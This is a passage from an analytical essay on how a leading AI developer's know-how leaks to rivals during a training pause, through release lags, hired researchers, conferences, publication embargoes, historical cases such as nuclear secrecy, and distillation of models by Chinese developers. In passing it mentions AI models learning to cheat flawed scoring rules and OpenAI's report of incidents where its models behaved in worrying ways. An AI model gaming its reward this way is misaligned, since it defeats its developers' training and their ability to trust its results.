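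The same uncertainty affects reasoning models. OpenAI had probably finished developing o1 some time before announcing it. The Epoch AI essay on copying cites word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the approach within about two weeks of the announcement. If this is true, Anthropic waited about five months before releasing its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and an outsider judging by release dates would have greatly overestimated how long the reproduction took.

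The measured lag of open-weight models also depends on which companies choose to publish. Alibaba releases many open models but keeps its best ones closed, and Meta has moved away from its earlier commitment to open release. If more companies kept their best models closed, the measured lag would grow even if know-how spread as fast as before. A developer that relied on this lag to decide how long it could safely pause might not know that a competitor had already caught up in private.

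### A comparison with manufacturing

Technology leaks quickly in other industries too. The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American manufacturing firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). On average, rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally had detailed information about how a new product or process worked within about a year. Processes tended to leak more slowly than products because firms could develop them with less outside contact.

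Mansfield measured how long rivals took to get the information, and warned that imitation could take much longer because a manufacturer might still have to work around patents, build prototypes and equip a factory. RoseTTAFold and R1 appeared in less time than Mansfield's firms typically reported for the information alone, even though their developers also had to build and train working systems. An AI developer that already has a suitable cluster can test a new method without building a factory, which removes much of the delay that protected manufacturers after rivals learned their secrets.

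The comparison is loose, because Mansfield asked firms about their new technology in general, while GPT-3, AlphaFold 2 and o1 were famous results that many rivals had strong reasons to copy. Less well-known methods may spread more slowly, because a rival may not know that a training technique exists unless someone who has used it tells them.

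## What researchers carry with them when they change employer

A follower that hires one of the leader's researchers can learn about methods that the leader hasn't published and its products don't reveal. The researcher can pass on some of this knowledge in minutes, such as the fact that a certain technique works. Much of the rest is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people have not written down and often cannot fully write down. People usually acquire it by working with someone who already has it.

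### Copying a laser

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version could make another in a few days. In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their staff, and later the North American scientists from whom the technique had come.

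Nobody Collins spoke to had got a laser working from written sources alone, although several had tried. The successful laboratories had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had a working laser, or had taken on someone from such a laboratory. Help from an intermediary who had never built the laser was not enough. Four of the twelve transfers he mapped involved a person moving for a long period.

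Secrecy was part of the reason. One of the Canadians said that a published article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it", and some scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing more. But the builders also didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. Another laboratory tried to follow the equations and found it impossible. Two other groups built working lasers without such precision. One filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and the other, an American group, used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

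Collins left open the possibility that written instructions could be enough. He mentioned a later article with scale drawings and part numbers, though one American group that set out to follow it first telephoned the authors and then changed the electrode material. Laboratories could also make progress independently. A British and a French laboratory built a more advanced version at most six months after the Canadians.

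Missing skill can cause much longer delays. Russian physicists measured the quality factor of sapphire about 20 years before anyone in the West repeated the result in 1999. The quality factor describes how slowly vibrations in a crystal die away. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not reached Western laboratories.

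### Copying a bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that tacit knowledge is also crucial to designing nuclear weapons. They claimed that if all the designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would partly have to reinvent the bomb.

By early 1943, physicists on the American atomic bomb project understood the principle of the weapon well, and many expected the remaining design work to be easy. The first plans for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for 43 people. Less than three years later its technical staff numbered about 3,000, largely because the practical engineering problems had turned out to be much harder than expected.

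The Soviet Union tried to copy the American plutonium bomb from a detailed diagram and description supplied by the spy Klaus Fuchs. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, this took four years, slightly longer than the original project. The leader of the Soviet design team said Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work. Some of the delay came from having to build an atomic industry, which had little to do with design skill.

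More than 20 members of Britain's wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, and they could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked. But none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. Britain took five years to copy the bomb, partly because the project struggled to get skilled staff and had fewer resources for producing plutonium.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The weapons designers among them said that even their most detailed computer simulations required judgment about which results to trust, and that a new designer needed about five years to become useful. One had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook and failed. MacKenzie acknowledges that some testimony of this kind served the campaign against a ban on nuclear testing.

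The same history shows that a determined follower can succeed without experienced recruits. The Soviet Union, France and China all built atomic bombs without extensive personal contact with an earlier design team. Knowing that others had succeeded also helped. Many people in France thought the project was too ambitious for any country but a superpower until Britain tested its bomb in 1952.

### What an AI researcher knows

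AI development relies less on physical skill than building lasers or bombs does, because anyone who has a program can copy it exactly. But a researcher who lawfully changes employer leaves the code behind and takes only what they remember and know how to do. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* reports that the most sought-after researchers bring judgment about which ideas to pursue, experience of running enormous experiments, and the ability to attract other good scientists. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) likewise cautions that a lot of compute does not guarantee a powerful model, because training one is difficult engineering that requires talented researchers.

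Training settings are the easiest knowledge to pass on. One example is the learning rate, which controls how much a model's weights change at each step. An engineer can remember many such numbers and explain them in an afternoon. They may also know how far each number can vary before the run fails, which readers can't learn from a paper that reports only the final values.

Debugging a large training run is harder to teach. Meta's engineers had most of the settings they needed for OPT-175B and still struggled to keep the run going. Someone who has seen a model's prediction error jump before may know whether to wait, restart from an earlier saved copy or look for a faulty chip. Much of this skill is probably tacit in Collins's sense, because the engineer may not be able to list every sign they respond to.

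Researchers also learn to judge which improvements seen in small experiments will carry over to a large model. This judgment is valuable because small tests can mislead, as they did with multi-query attention. A researcher who has watched many ideas succeed or fail in large runs can better guess whether the next one will work, but a new employer may have to take those guesses on trust.

Finally, a researcher knows which experiments failed. Suppose a follower is considering ten methods, each of which takes a month to test, and exactly one of them works. If all ten look equally promising, the follower will need 5.5 months on average to find it. A recruit who can rule out six of them cuts the average to 2.5 months, even without knowing which of the other four works. The recruit can pass on this knowledge in a single conversation, but a follower could not get it by studying the leader's products,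 which contain only the methods that worked.

These differences affect how quickly a recruit helps. A list of failures is useful on the recruit's first day, but debugging skill helps mainly while the recruit is there to use or teach it.

### Evidence from engineers' patents

Patents provide a way to measure what firms learn by hiring, because each patent cites earlier ones. If an engineer who has changed firms keeps building on the former employer's inventions, the citations may show it. *Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) studied the patents of engineers who had moved from American to foreign firms. These engineers built on their previous firms' ideas more often than did colleagues who had never worked there.

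Song and colleagues then used regressions for count data and found that hiring was more likely to transfer knowledge if the hiring firm was less committed to its own established technology, if the engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already knew, and if the engineer worked outside the firm's core areas. A follower that already uses most of the leader's methods might therefore learn less from a recruit than a follower that lacks a whole technique. This fits the earlier distinction between self-reliant and dependent followers, although the study did not cover AI companies.

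*Markets for Inventors*, a study of IBM, found that the quality of an inventor's work was one factor in whether they moved to another firm. A follower may therefore recruit unusually able people, and some of what they achieve would come from their talent rather than from what they learned at the leader.

Knowledge can also flow back to the former employer. *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?* found that semiconductor firms that lost employees became more likely to cite the patents of the firms that hired them. This may happen because former colleagues stay in touch, so a leading AI developer that paused might keep learning from its followers in the same way.

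Patent citations capture only part of the knowledge that researchers take to a new employer. They record inventions that firms have published, so they provide little evidence about unpublished settings or failed experiments.

### Liang Mong-song

In one well-known case, a single chip engineer, Liang Mong-song, may have helped a follower overtake a leader. Liang spent 17 years at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, where he helped develop FinFET, an energy-saving transistor design. He left in 2009, after TSMC passed him over for promotion and moved him to a programme for mature technology. He then taught at a South Korean university affiliated with Samsung, one of TSMC's main rivals, and in July 2011 became chief technology officer of Samsung's chip division.

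TSMC sued Liang. TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015), a note by a Taiwanese law firm, reports that the trial court ordered him not to disclose TSMC's trade secrets or information about its research staff. The court refused to bar him from working for Samsung because his non-compete agreement had expired. The appeal court barred him from doing so until the end of 2015, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in August 2015. Display Daily's *TSMC Wins Ruling Against Former Executive* reports that the Supreme Court did so because his work for Samsung would severely impair TSMC's competitiveness.

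These orders restricted what Liang could do in future. The South China Morning Post's *Are Taiwan's job-hopping chip engineers traitors or patriots?* says the Supreme Court found that he had handed over trade secrets, but the law firm describes this only as TSMC's accusation. Chen (2015), who obtained the two lower courts' judgments, quotes the appeal court in *The Liang Mong-song Story* as basing its ban on "fears" that TSMC's secrets had been infringed.

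The claim that Liang transformed Samsung's technology comes from TSMC and from commentators. TSMC's outside experts compared several generations of chips under electron microscopes. Samsung's older chips resembled those of IBM, the original source of its technology, but later generations looked more and more like TSMC's. The experts listed seven key manufacturing steps that had become nearly identical. In December 2014, Samsung began mass production of FinFET chips at least six months ahead of TSMC. An executive at a chip design company told Chen that Samsung could not have caught up so fast unless someone had passed on know-how.

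That suspicion is reasonable, but similar chips do not show who supplied the methods. Five of Liang's former TSMC colleagues also went to Samsung, and any company with a good enough microscope can study a rival's finished products. Knowledge could also have moved before Liang formally joined Samsung. The appeal court learned that TSMC had found he had been teaching at Samsung's corporate university, inside a factory complex, where his ten students were experienced Samsung employees. Even if Liang made the difference, Samsung took more than three years after hiring him to move ahead.

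In 2017 Liang moved again, to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. Lien and Shen reported in *Will Mong-song Liang face another trade secrets lawsuit?* that SMIC expected him to help it begin FinFET production. This suggests that his experience still had value eight years after he left TSMC.

### Moves between AI laboratories

AI researchers often move directly between the leading developers. On 18 June 2026 Noam Shazeer, an inventor of the transformer and a co-leader of Google's Gemini models, announced that he was leaving Google for OpenAI. According to Search Engine Journal, Google had brought him back only in 2024, through a reported $2.7 billion deal with his company Character.AI. Two days later John Jumper, who had led the AlphaFold project, said he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic after nearly nine years.

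These two researchers probably take different knowledge with them. Shazeer would know a lot about how Google trains its main language models. Jumper is best known for his work on proteins, which fits Anthropic's growing interest in AI for science. He planned to take time off before starting.

Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, lost several of its founders to larger companies. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in October 2025. In January 2026 Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz returned to OpenAI. Sharma notes in *OpenAI Draws Founders Back as Murati Lab Struggles to Hold Talent* that the start-up had fewer than 50 employees and had not yet launched a product. Zoph had left OpenAI again by late June. In July another founder, Lilian Weng, announced her departure. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* cites a report by The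 Information that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on using AI systems to improve future ones.

Staff who leave a company and later return can carry know-how both ways. Someone who leaves OpenAI for a start-up takes OpenAI's methods with them, and brings back what the start-up has learned if they return. People also move in groups, because a well-known recruit can attract former colleagues. If several members of a team join the same follower, it may acquire more of the leader's working practices than any of them could bring alone.

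News reports are a poor guide to how often researchers change employer because they concentrate on famous people. An engineer who knows how to keep a large training run going can change jobs without attracting attention. Axios reports that more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, as part of the background to a lawsuit by Apple. That number can't be converted into a leak rate, because it includes people who joined over many years and doesn't show how many move each year or how many of them worked on AI.

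A pause could lead more researchers to leave for other employers. Researchers told Axios that they care about access to compute and influence over what gets built, as well as pay. A developer that has stopped its largest training runs can offer them less compute and less influence.

### Meta's attempt to hire its way forward

Meta's recruitment drive tests whether a company can get near the frontier of AI by paying for talent. In 2025 it spent heavily to bring leading researchers into a new group under Alexandr Wang. It hired the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. It also tried to acquire Thinking Machines, and later recruited that company's co-founder Andrew Tulloch. Several of Meta's new researchers soon left, some of them for OpenAI.

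In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which Axios described in *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* as the first model from the new leadership. The recruits may have helped to deliver it within about a year of their arrival. The release doesn't establish how close Meta had come to the frontier, and even a high rank on benchmarks would not show how much the recruits had contributed.

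The main difficulty is separating the effect of the recruits from that of compute. Meta had trained large models for years before the hiring drive and already had the chips and engineers. If a company hires leading researchers while expanding its clusters, its next model should improve for both reasons. A better test would compare Meta's models from before and after the recruitment with other developers' models trained on the same amount of compute, but Mertens and colleagues' data end too early for this. The clusters also let Meta's recruits put their knowledge to use, which they could not have done at a university or small start-up.

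Meta may have lost less from the early departures than it appears, because a recruit who stays for three months can describe training settings and failed experiments. But judgment takes longer to pass on, and a team that keeps losing members may not work together long enough to learn it. Axios notes that research programmes depend on trust and shared knowledge, and that frequent departures interrupt projects and unsettle the people who remain.

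### Why one recruit is rarely enough

Large AI projects divide the work among many people. Someone who designs the model may know little about how the company filters its data or keeps thousands of chips working together. Britain's atomic bomb project had this problem even though it had more than 20 people from Los Alamos, because they had not taken part in all of the laboratory's work. A follower that hires one researcher may get an excellent account of one part of the leader's method and only a rough outline of the rest.

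A researcher's skill also depends on the tools and colleagues they work with. They may be used to software that finds faulty chips automatically, or to colleagues who can explain an odd result. If the new employer has neither, the researcher has to help build something similar before they can work at the same speed. This takes less time at a large laboratory that already has comparable systems, which is another reason why the laboratories closest behind a paused leader gain most from its former staff.

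Researchers' knowledge also goes out of date, although general judgment about how to run experiments probably lasts longer than any particular training recipe. Normally, a departing researcher's knowledge of the leader's methods falls behind as soon as the leader develops new ones. A pause slows this process. If the leader has stopped developing new models, a researcher who left in the first month of the pause may know its best methods as well as one who leaves in the fifth.

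## Papers, conferences and conversation

Researchers who stay at the leading company can still help its followers, because they write papers, give talks and have friends at other companies. They pass on less this way than a researcher hired by a follower would, but what they reveal can save the follower time.

Suppose the leader's researchers spend three months rewarding a model for each step of its reasoning, give up, and find that a simpler method works. Their paper describes the simpler method and leaves out the failure. After a conference talk, someone asks whether they tried rewarding individual steps, and the speaker says they dropped the idea. One member of the team shares a house with an engineer from a follower, who notices that she is working all weekend because a large training run has restarted. Another team member interviews for a job at the same follower. The interviewer asks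 how he would train a model for long tasks, and he answers from experience without mentioning his employer's projects. Even if he turns the job down, the follower has his answer, and the question suggests to him what the follower is struggling with.

### Why engineers help their rivals

Some of this exchange is deliberate. In *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988), the economist Eric von Hippel found that American minimills, steelworks that melt scrap instead of smelting ore, routinely gave one another technical help in the 1980s. He and his interviewees called this trading. An engineer with a difficult problem would phone someone he had met at a conference, often an employee of a competing firm. The engineer he phoned usually helped if the answer seemed useful to the caller but not vital to the helper's own firm, and expected similar help later. Some firms trained a competitor's workers free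 of charge or sent staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment.

Von Hippel interviewed managers at the four largest producers and at six others chosen at random, and all ten firms traded know-how. He added an eleventh firm, Quanex, because others had named it as an exception. Quanex allowed no plant visits and thought it had nothing to learn from the other firms. The evidence is the managers' own accounts, mostly given by telephone, but these were detailed and closely matched.

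The firms insisted on getting information in return for what they shared. "How much is exchanged depends on what the other guy knows," said someone at one firm. Collins had found the same preference for reciprocity among the laboratories that built TEA lasers.

Von Hippel explained the pattern with a simple model in which two firms each have one piece of know-how that the other lacks. Using a piece of know-how is worth R to a firm, and keeping its own piece from the rival is worth an extra ΔR. The table shows what one firm earns.

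| | Rival shares | Rival keeps its secret |
|---|---|---|
| Firm shares | 2R | R |
| Firm keeps its secret | 2R + ΔR | R + ΔR |

In any single exchange, a firm does better by taking its rival's help and giving nothing in return. But the two firms deal with each other repeatedly, and a rival soon stops helping a firm that gives nothing back. Each firm is therefore choosing between lasting cooperation, which earns it 2R, and lasting secrecy, which earns it R + ΔR. Cooperation is better if R is greater than ΔR. Von Hippel thought R was greater for most know-how, because a competent rival could work it out alone with some time and money.

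People stop trading know-how when exclusive knowledge becomes more valuable. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they normally helped one another freely, but stopped sharing anything relevant to a large government contract while firms were bidding for it. They started sharing again after the contract was awarded.

A pause should make the leader less willing to trade. Suppose R is 10 and ΔR is 6, so that cooperation earns each firm 20 and secrecy earns 16. If the leader can't use what it learns until it resumes training, the follower's know-how might be worth only 5 to it. Cooperation then earns the leader 15, which is less than it earns from secrecy. ΔR may also rise, because a paused leader has little besides its existing knowledge to keep it ahead.

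Individual engineers decide what to say on the phone, and their interests can differ from their employer's. Von Hippel suggested that some help competitors partly to improve their chances of a job there, though they still have reason to protect vital secrets, because nobody wants to hire someone likely to give away secrets. Researchers who expect a long pause may care more about their chances of a job elsewhere. Engineers also reveal valuable techniques by mistake. One minimill earned an extra $140 a ton for several years because only it could roll a particular shape. It apparently lost that advantage when its production staff explained the technique to a competitor at a trade association meeting, which infuriated its sales department.

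Cutting off all such contact would also hurt the leader, because it would hear less about its followers' progress. It needs that information to judge how long it can pause without losing its lead.

### How much AI researchers give away

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that outsiders could easily learn the leading laboratories' secrets. They could "just go to any SF party or look through the office windows", he wrote. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, although probably only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough. He predicted that American companies would leak the key advances towards human-level AI to China within 12 to 24 months.

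That period has passed, but his prediction is hard to check because he named no method that had leaked in conversation. His firmest example is the arrest of a Google employee accused of copying code, but that is alleged theft, not gossip. He also said friends had told him that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had sent job offers to nearly everyone listed as an author on Google's Gemini paper. If that is true, a paper can help a rival find people to recruit even when it reveals little about the method.

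The specialists at RAND's 2025 workshop shared his concern about casual conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that AI researchers may be easy to draw out because they are used to discussing their work openly and may not know which details their employer wants to protect. They are also less careful at dinners and poster sessions, where someone can steer a friendly conversation towards a secret without seeming to. The study gives real cases of many other ways of obtaining secrets, but none of this one.

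This is weak evidence because Aschenbrenner and the workshop participants may have heard the same rumours. Their agreement also doesn't show how often a conversation has changed what a rival built, and both parties to a leak have reason to keep quiet about it. Interviews with researchers at several AI laboratories, modelled on von Hippel's, would provide better evidence than either source.

Aschenbrenner's own comparison with trading firms suggests that companies can keep even secrets that are quick to explain. People at such firms told him they could destroy their employer's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor, yet the firms stay ahead. If so, AI researchers' openness may be partly a professional habit that a company could change.

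### From open papers to embargoes

A company has more control over papers than over conversation, and the leading American laboratories have been publishing less for years. Google published the design of the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Albergotti (2024) reports in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* that technology companies had attracted academics with high pay and a promise that they could keep publishing.

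OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gave rivals most of the main settings. Its report on GPT-4, in March 2023, withheld the model's size, architecture, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had been wrong to share its research so widely. Google reportedly adopted a policy that year of holding back AI papers until it had used the findings in its products (Fox Business, *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*).

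In 2025, seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times that the company had introduced stricter vetting of research papers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* adds that papers the company considers strategic must wait six months before publication. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now."

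A six-month embargo protects a method only if rivals would need more than six months to find it on their own. Given the lags of three to seven months described earlier, some will have found it by the time the paper appears. The embargo also works badly in a pause, because a paper finished just before the pause would come out six months into it, when the leader has nothing newer to keep it ahead. A pausing developer would therefore need to extend its embargoes as well as stop its training runs.

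The companies now disclose more about what their models do than about how they make them. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its research Claude leads, and OpenAI described six incidents in which its models had behaved in unexpected or worrying ways. Stanford University's AI Index found in 2026 that the most advanced models were the least transparent, with little disclosure about training, according to Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026). Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that DeepMind employees in London are frustrated by legally binding restrictions on what they may say in public.

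Several Chinese developers publish more. DeepSeek, for example, described failed attempts in its paper on R1. In its 2025 report on Kimi K2, Moonshot AI explained how it had changed its optimisation method to prevent sudden jumps in the model's prediction error, the problem that had repeatedly interrupted Meta's training of OPT-175B. If a method leaks from a paused leader to a developer that publishes, it can soon reach all the others.

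Banning papers altogether could backfire. Researchers build their reputations by publishing, and some joined their companies on the understanding that they could. If a pause takes away both their large training runs and their papers, more of them may leave, and they would take far more know-how with them than their papers would have revealed.

### Safety research that improves models

A developer that pauses to do safety research has good reason to publish the results. Followers are still training models, and a technique that makes those models safer does the most good if they adopt it, but the same technique may also help them catch up.

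Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced its modern form in 2017, partly to give AI systems goals that are hard to write as a formula. They tested it on Atari games and simulated robots. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. The method made models follow instructions better, which improves safety and is also much of what customers pay for.

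The safety work done during the pauses of 2026 could also improve AI capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic both spent part of that time checking their training environments. A better way to detect flawed scoring rules would stop models from learning to cheat, but it would also make reinforcement learning more productive. With such a method, DeepSeek might have got further with its abandoned attempt to reward individual reasoning steps.

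The simplest way to sort results is by subject. According to Albergotti, Anthropic said in 2024 that it was committed to publishing all its safety research while it held back findings about capabilities. Such a rule is easy to apply to a test for dangerous knowledge, for example, but it doesn't settle whether to publish work on human feedback, which belongs in both categories.

Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, two AI safety researchers, proposed in 2022 that the field judge work by its effects and favour research that improves safety without advancing general capabilities. A developer could apply this to publication by training models with and without a new technique and testing both for safety and general ability. These tests may miss effects on ability that appear only later or at a larger scale, as happened with multi-query attention. Similarly, a reviewer in 2017 could hardly have used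 tests on Atari games to measure how training with human feedback would affect chatbots.

A developer can also share a result with selected people, as rivals already do when they all benefit. Von Hippel noted that chemical companies shared information about the hazards of dioxin, and that a group of firms might trade information among themselves while excluding foreign competitors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now exchange findings on how to stop Chinese developers from distilling their models, according to a Bloomberg report cited in iPress' *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*. Selective sharing works less well when the people who most need a safety technique are followers outside the group.

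Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let some outside evaluators work inside their companies, but worry that these evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Precautions under discussion include having employees observe the evaluators and barring anyone from evaluating two laboratories at the same time. To explain a risk, an evaluator may need information that the company regards as a trade secret, and this has led to disputes over redactions.

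A company that sorts its own research has a conflict of interest, whichever test it uses. Former DeepMind researchers said the company had held back work that showed Google's models performing poorly, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. An outside reviewer would have less reason to suppress such results, but would also be one more person who knows the secrets.

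### What the fission physicists gave away by going quiet

Nuclear physicists faced a similar choice in 1939. They had just learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction would be possible, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, urged colleagues in America and Europe not to publish their measurements, because he feared German scientists would use them. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr objected that secrecy must never enter physics.

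In Paris, Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused Szilard's request, and in April his group published an estimate that each split released about 3.5 neutrons. After that refusal, Szilard and his colleague Enrico Fermi also let their papers appear. By the end of the month, physicists in Germany had written to their government about the possible uses of uranium. Szilard's plan needed every leading laboratory to take part, so Joliot-Curie's refusal ended it.

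American physicists tried again in 1940. Journal editors agreed to send sensitive papers to a committee, which asked authors to postpone publication. By then Fermi had reluctantly agreed to withhold a measurement suggesting that graphite could slow neutrons well enough to sustain a chain reaction. In early 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it was unsuitable. With no American figure to check this against, the Germans chose heavy water, which was scarce. Aschenbrenner argues that this mistake doomed their project. It probably set them back, but in 1942 the German army also judged that a bomb would come too late for the war, and the project always had far fewer resources than the American one.

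The silence had a different effect in the Soviet Union. Georgy Flerov, a physicist, had helped to discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron, and he expected the Americans to respond. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, he looked through foreign journals in a library in Voronezh. He found no response, and the leading American researchers had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. The government approved a small one that autumn. His letter may not have been decisive, because Soviet spies had been reporting on British plans for a bomb since 1941.

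Secrecy thus kept a useful number from the Germans but helped Flerov guess what the Americans were doing. Even a hint this general can save a follower time. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the bomb project that left out the most technical secrets. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the historian Michael Gordin's view that the report still helped Soviet scientists, partly because its omissions hinted at which methods probably would not work.

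An AI developer that suddenly stopped publishing on one subject would give its followers a similar hint. It could make the gap less obvious by delaying all its papers equally, but that would also delay its safety results. Even if it hid the gap, its explanation for the pause might reveal as much as the gap would have. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities, every follower learned that such abilities were probably within reach.

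## What rivals can work out without an insider

A follower that hires nobody from the leader and hears no gossip can still learn from the leader's products. It can train its own model on answers from the leader's model, a method called distillation, or study the product for clues about how the leader built it. It can also look for the same methods on its own. A developer that stops training but keeps selling access to its models, as OpenAI did in August 2026, does little to prevent any of this.

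### How distillation works

A developer that wants to distil another company's model first collects questions that call for a particular skill, such as repairing faulty code. It sends them to the stronger model, the teacher, and records the answers. It then throws out the bad answers, for example by running the repaired code to see whether it works, and trains its own model, the student, to give the remaining answers to the same questions. The teacher can also write new practice problems or grade the student's attempts.

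Distillation saves compute because the student model gets worked solutions, whereas a model in reinforcement learning may fail at a hard problem many times before it succeeds. American developers now use more than half of their compute for such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. As leaders use more compute for trial and error, followers can save more by distilling the result.

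Most distillation is uncontroversial. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and OpenAI offers business customers tools to customise its models this way, as the think tank CNAS (2026) notes. The controversy is about companies that use distillation to train competing models, which breaks the seller's terms of service.

### How much a student learns

When DeepSeek released R1, it also used R1's answers to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The table gives scores that Epoch AI collected on the AIME mathematics competition, a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each piece of text.

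| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student scored fairly close to R1 on all three tests. The smallest kept most of R1's MATH score but just over a third of its AIME score, so an easier test can understate how much a student has failed to learn.

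Epoch AI estimates that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability several-fold, but the saving varies widely by test. Matching the distilled Qwen models without distillation would take several times more pretraining compute on GPQA and at least hundreds of times more on MATH. Two broader comparisons support the several-fold estimate. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as much text, although distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's small "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from, but human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

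The essay calls this evidence patchy. One comparison measures a saving in data and the other a saving in parameters, and neither is easy to convert into compute. Distilled models may do better on popular tests than in general use, and OpenAI's mini models are often worse at recalling facts. A developer that wants a model to reason well in many settings probably still has to do large-scale reinforcement learning itself.

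A follower also needs enough compute to train and run a fairly large student model, so distillation most helps the followers already closest to a paused leader.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*).

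| Developer | Exchanges alleged | Main abilities targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically censored topics |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through technical data attached to the requests, and says it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

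The three accusations should not be given equal weight, because the volumes differ so much. Epoch AI suggests that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), whereas about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. At the same number of tokens per exchange, Moonshot would have collected about 26 billion and DeepSeek just over 1 billion. DeepSeek's total looks too small to explain much of its progress, although even a modest number of good grades could have helped with reinforcement learning.

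Later allegations involved much larger volumes. Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators linked to Alibaba, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* by the American think tank SCSP. In September, Anthropic said that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. SCSP cautions that nobody has independently verified the counts it lists.

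Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, reported for the state newspaper Global Times that China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers around the world use, including American ones. DeepSeek had earlier said that it did not deliberately add OpenAI's answers to V3's training data. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that when the American claims focused on Kimi K3 in July, some researchers defended the model by pointing to a lack of evidence, and some of them praised its technical innovations.

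### How much distillation explains

Helen Toner, who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told senators in April that distilling American models was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies kept up (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). She thinks the evidence that these companies distil American models is strong. A developer can use distillation to speed up or skip some stages of training, but not to copy a whole model. Toner considered several other factors at least as important, including Chinese researchers' own inventions, and said public information did not show how much distillation contributed.

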